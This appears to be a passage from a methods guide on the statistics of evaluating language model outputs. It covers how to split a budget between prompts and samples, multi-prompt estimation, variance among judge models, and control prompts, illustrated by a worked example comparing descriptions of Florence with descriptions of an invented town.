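A small pilot study can show whether to add more prompts or more samples per prompt. In the Florence example, the within-prompt variance is about ten times the between-prompt variance. With 200 samples per prompt, the within-prompt term is about a twentieth of the between-prompt term, so more samples from the same prompts would barely reduce the standard error. If she had divided the same 2,000 samples among 100 prompts, with 20 samples each, the standard error would have been about 1.5 points instead of 3.9.

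New prompts take time to write and check, so they usually cost more than additional samples. If a prompt costs c_p and a sample costs c_s, the most efficient number of samples per prompt is:

R = √((c_p/c_s) × (σ_w²/σ_b²))

If writing a prompt costs as much as 40 samples, this is √(40 × 10), or 20 samples per prompt.

Repeated runs can reduce the variance of a benchmark score only so far, for the same reason. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* gives intraclass correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 for models on a programming benchmark. Here, the intraclass correlation is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between problems. Rerunning could therefore reduce the variance by at most 5% at a correlation of 0.95, and by at most 41% at 0.59.

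In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) suggest a way to choose how many versions of a prompt to test. They run a reference model on 100 versions of a benchmark's prompts and find how many are needed to bring its average score and variance within 0.01 of the results for all 100, with 90% confidence. They then use that number for the other models.

However, the number of prompt versions estimated from a reference model can be too low for another model. On MMLU, the variance in scores between prompt versions was 0.0002 for Llama 3.3 70B, the reference model, but 0.0031 for DeepSeek-V3. By the standard formula, estimating the average score to within one percentage point with 90% confidence requires about six versions for Llama and 84 for DeepSeek. Lior and colleagues acknowledge that the number needed depends on both the model and the benchmark. They compared greedy decoding with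 sampling only in an initial test, so it remains unclear how the decoder affects this number.

Testing 100 prompts doesn't have to cost 100 times as much as testing one. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, present PromptEval, a method that tests a small selection of combinations of template and question and estimates the rest. In its simplest version, each template i has a score θᵢ for how well it works, and each question j has a difficulty βⱼ:

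P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

For a question of difficulty 0, a template with a score of 0 gives a 50% chance of a correct answer, and one with a score of 1 gives 73%. The method estimates each template's score from the questions it was tested on, and each question's difficulty from the templates that included it.

Maia Polo and colleagues report that PromptEval gives accurate estimates using as many model answers as two to four ordinary evaluations. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a full test of 100 templates would take 1.4 million answers, while PromptEval would need roughly 28,000 to 56,000. It estimates the typical score better than the scores of the best and worst templates. The simple version also assumes that a good template helps on every question, so it can't represent one that helps on some questions and hurts on others.

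The choice of judge model can affect results more than the wording of the prompt. Messing had three judge models rate the safety of 141 answers. Differences between the judges accounted for 44% of the uncertainty in the average rating, and disagreements about particular answers for another 17%, while the overall effect of the prompt's wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost, while a design at 120 times the cost reduced it by only another 5%. The judge's own prompt can also affect results. When Maia Polo and colleagues gave a judge 100 different prompt templates, the ranking of four models changed in 36% of them.

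For a single prompt, the number of samples needed depends on the precision the researcher wants. If the share is around 34%, an interval of ±5 points requires about 345 samples, and ±1 point requires about 8,600. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of data science tasks, repeats each prompt about 100 times, which gives an interval of about ±10 points at worst. *Stochastic CHAOS* recommends 4 to 16 samples per test item. That can greatly improve an average over many items, but 16 samples of one prompt have a 44% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs 5% of the time.

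Researchers don't have to fix the number of samples in advance. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a set of guidelines for software engineering research, recommends sampling until the estimate reaches a preset precision or the budget runs out. This is much safer than stopping as soon as a result becomes significant, which makes false positives more likely.

Better analysis can also reduce the number of samples needed. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a method for dividing a budget between tasks and repeated runs that uses agreement between the runs. On a programming benchmark, with 1,100 outputs for each model configuration, its intervals were typically 30.6% narrower than those from random sampling, which would need about twice as many outputs to match them. However, no such method can compensate for a poor choice of prompts.

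### Control prompts

Even if golden light appears in 20% of descriptions of Florence, the cause could be the request for a description rather than Florence. A control prompt tests this by keeping the request and removing the content of interest. The researcher replaces "Florence" in all ten prompts with "Tarnevico", an invented town, and draws another 200 samples for each prompt. The table shows the percentage of answers that mention golden light, with her original wording as prompt 1.

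| Town | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 34 | 8 | 22 | 41 | 5 | 19 | 28 | 12 | 25 | 6 | 20 |
| Tarnevico | 25 | 12 | 19 | 33 | 11 | 18 | 33 | 5 | 15 | 9 | 18 |

The control has to cover all ten prompts. If she had used only prompt 8 as her control, she would have compared Florence's 20% average with Tarnevico's 5% and concluded that Florence matters a great deal.

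Because both towns appear in the same ten prompts, she can compare them prompt by prompt. Wordings that produce a lot of golden light for Florence tend to do so for Tarnevico too, and subtracting one from the other removes this shared effect. The average difference is 2 points, with a standard error of 2.0. It would have been 4.9 if she had treated the two sets of prompts as unrelated. Miller recommends the same paired comparison for two models that answer the same questions. If their scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (The paper gives the reduction as a third, but its formula gives a half.)

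The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.5 to 6.5 points, so the claim that the model specifically associates Florence with golden light has no good support. A small association is still possible, but detecting it would take more prompts. With 100 prompts and the same spread of differences, the standard error would be 0.6 points, so a difference of 2 points would be clear.

Shuffling the labels is another way to test the difference. If the town doesn't matter, either figure in each column could just as well belong to Florence. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to assign the two figures in each column to the two towns. In 360 of them, or 35%, the average difference is at least 2 points in either direction, so a difference of this size is unremarkable.

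The choice of control determines what the comparison tests. "Tarnevico" sounds Italian, so comparing it with Florence tests whether the model associates golden light with Florence in particular. To test for an association with Italy, she would need towns whose names don't sound Italian. An invented name can also change the answers in unintended ways. If, in 30% of the samples, the model replied that it had never heard of Tarnevico, golden light would appear in 26% of the actual descriptions, not 18%. She should count such replies separately and include some real towns as further controls.

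A model can also repeat a word because it appears in the prompt. Zimmerman and colleagues therefore separated the effect of including material in a prompt from that of telling the model to use it. If one of the Florence prompts had asked for a "glowing" description, the control prompt would also need to contain that word.

Researchers can also use a control to correct a model's answers. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao and colleagues gave a model content-free inputs, such as "N/A" or an empty string, in place of the text it was supposed to classify. An unbiased model should give every label the same probability for these inputs. To correct a model that didn't, they divided each label's probability for a real text by its probability for the content-free input and rescaled the results to add up to one.

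Suppose a model that labels film reviews gives "positive" 70% and "negative" 30% when the review is just "N/A". For a real review, it gives 60% and 40%. Dividing each real-review probability by the matching "N/A" probability gives 0.86 and 1.33, which rescale to 39% and 61%, so the corrected label is negative. Zhao and colleagues reported that this correction raised the accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 percentage points.

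The correction assumes that "N/A" is neutral, but a model may have its own associations with an empty review. The earlier case study shows the same problem, where base models given an empty string produced definitions of members of groups. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei and colleagues, 2023) instead uses random words from the task's texts, which keeps the subject but removes most of the meaning. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) uses the model's average answer over a batch of real texts. This avoids artificial inputs, but if most of the reviews really are positive, the method may remove part of that real pattern as if it were bias.

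These methods correct for a general preference for certain labels, but not for a preference that appears only with certain content. Agreement with a control also does not prove that a pattern is absent. In the Florence example, golden light could appear for both towns for different reasons, such as travel writing about Florence in one case and a stock phrase for places the model has no information about in the other. Resampling from different points in the sentences, as described earlier, could help separate these explanations.

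### New prompts and other models

The researcher chose to study golden light because she saw it in the answers to her original prompt. She would probably not have noticed it if that prompt had rarely produced it, so including the prompt in the average biases the result upwards. Without that prompt, golden light appears in 18.4% of descriptions of Florence and 17.2% of descriptions of Tarnevico, and the difference shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.2.

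A stricter test uses prompts she has not yet run, ideally written by someone who doesn't know what she expects to find. Preregistration and blind coding, covered in the previous section, protect this test from selection. If the new prompts also give about 20% for both towns, she can claim that the model mentions golden light in about a fifth of its one-sentence descriptions of such towns at T = 1.

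Even new prompts can share a bias. All of hers ask for a single sentence, which may make the model more likely to use a striking image. If so, the 20% rate would apply only to one-sentence requests, and adding a thousand more of them would only make the estimate of that rate more precise. Requests for a paragraph, a letter home or a list of facts would be a better test. The variance formula can't detect a shared bias, because it compares the prompts only with each other.

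A language model can easily generate many prompts, but they may resemble each other more than prompts written by different people would. To test judge templates, Maia Polo and colleagues had ChatGPT write 10,000 variations and kept 100 after removing those that were too similar. The remaining prompts can still share one model's tendencies. Maia Polo and colleagues describe how to choose the set of prompts as an open question.

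Testing other models shows whether a pattern is particular to one of them. If three other models also mention golden light in about a fifth of their descriptions, the pattern is real but does not distinguish the first model. The similarity may come from similar training text or from the shared prompts, so the four results aren't independent confirmations. If the other models never mention golden light, the researcher should check that the services used comparable settings before she attributes the difference to the models.
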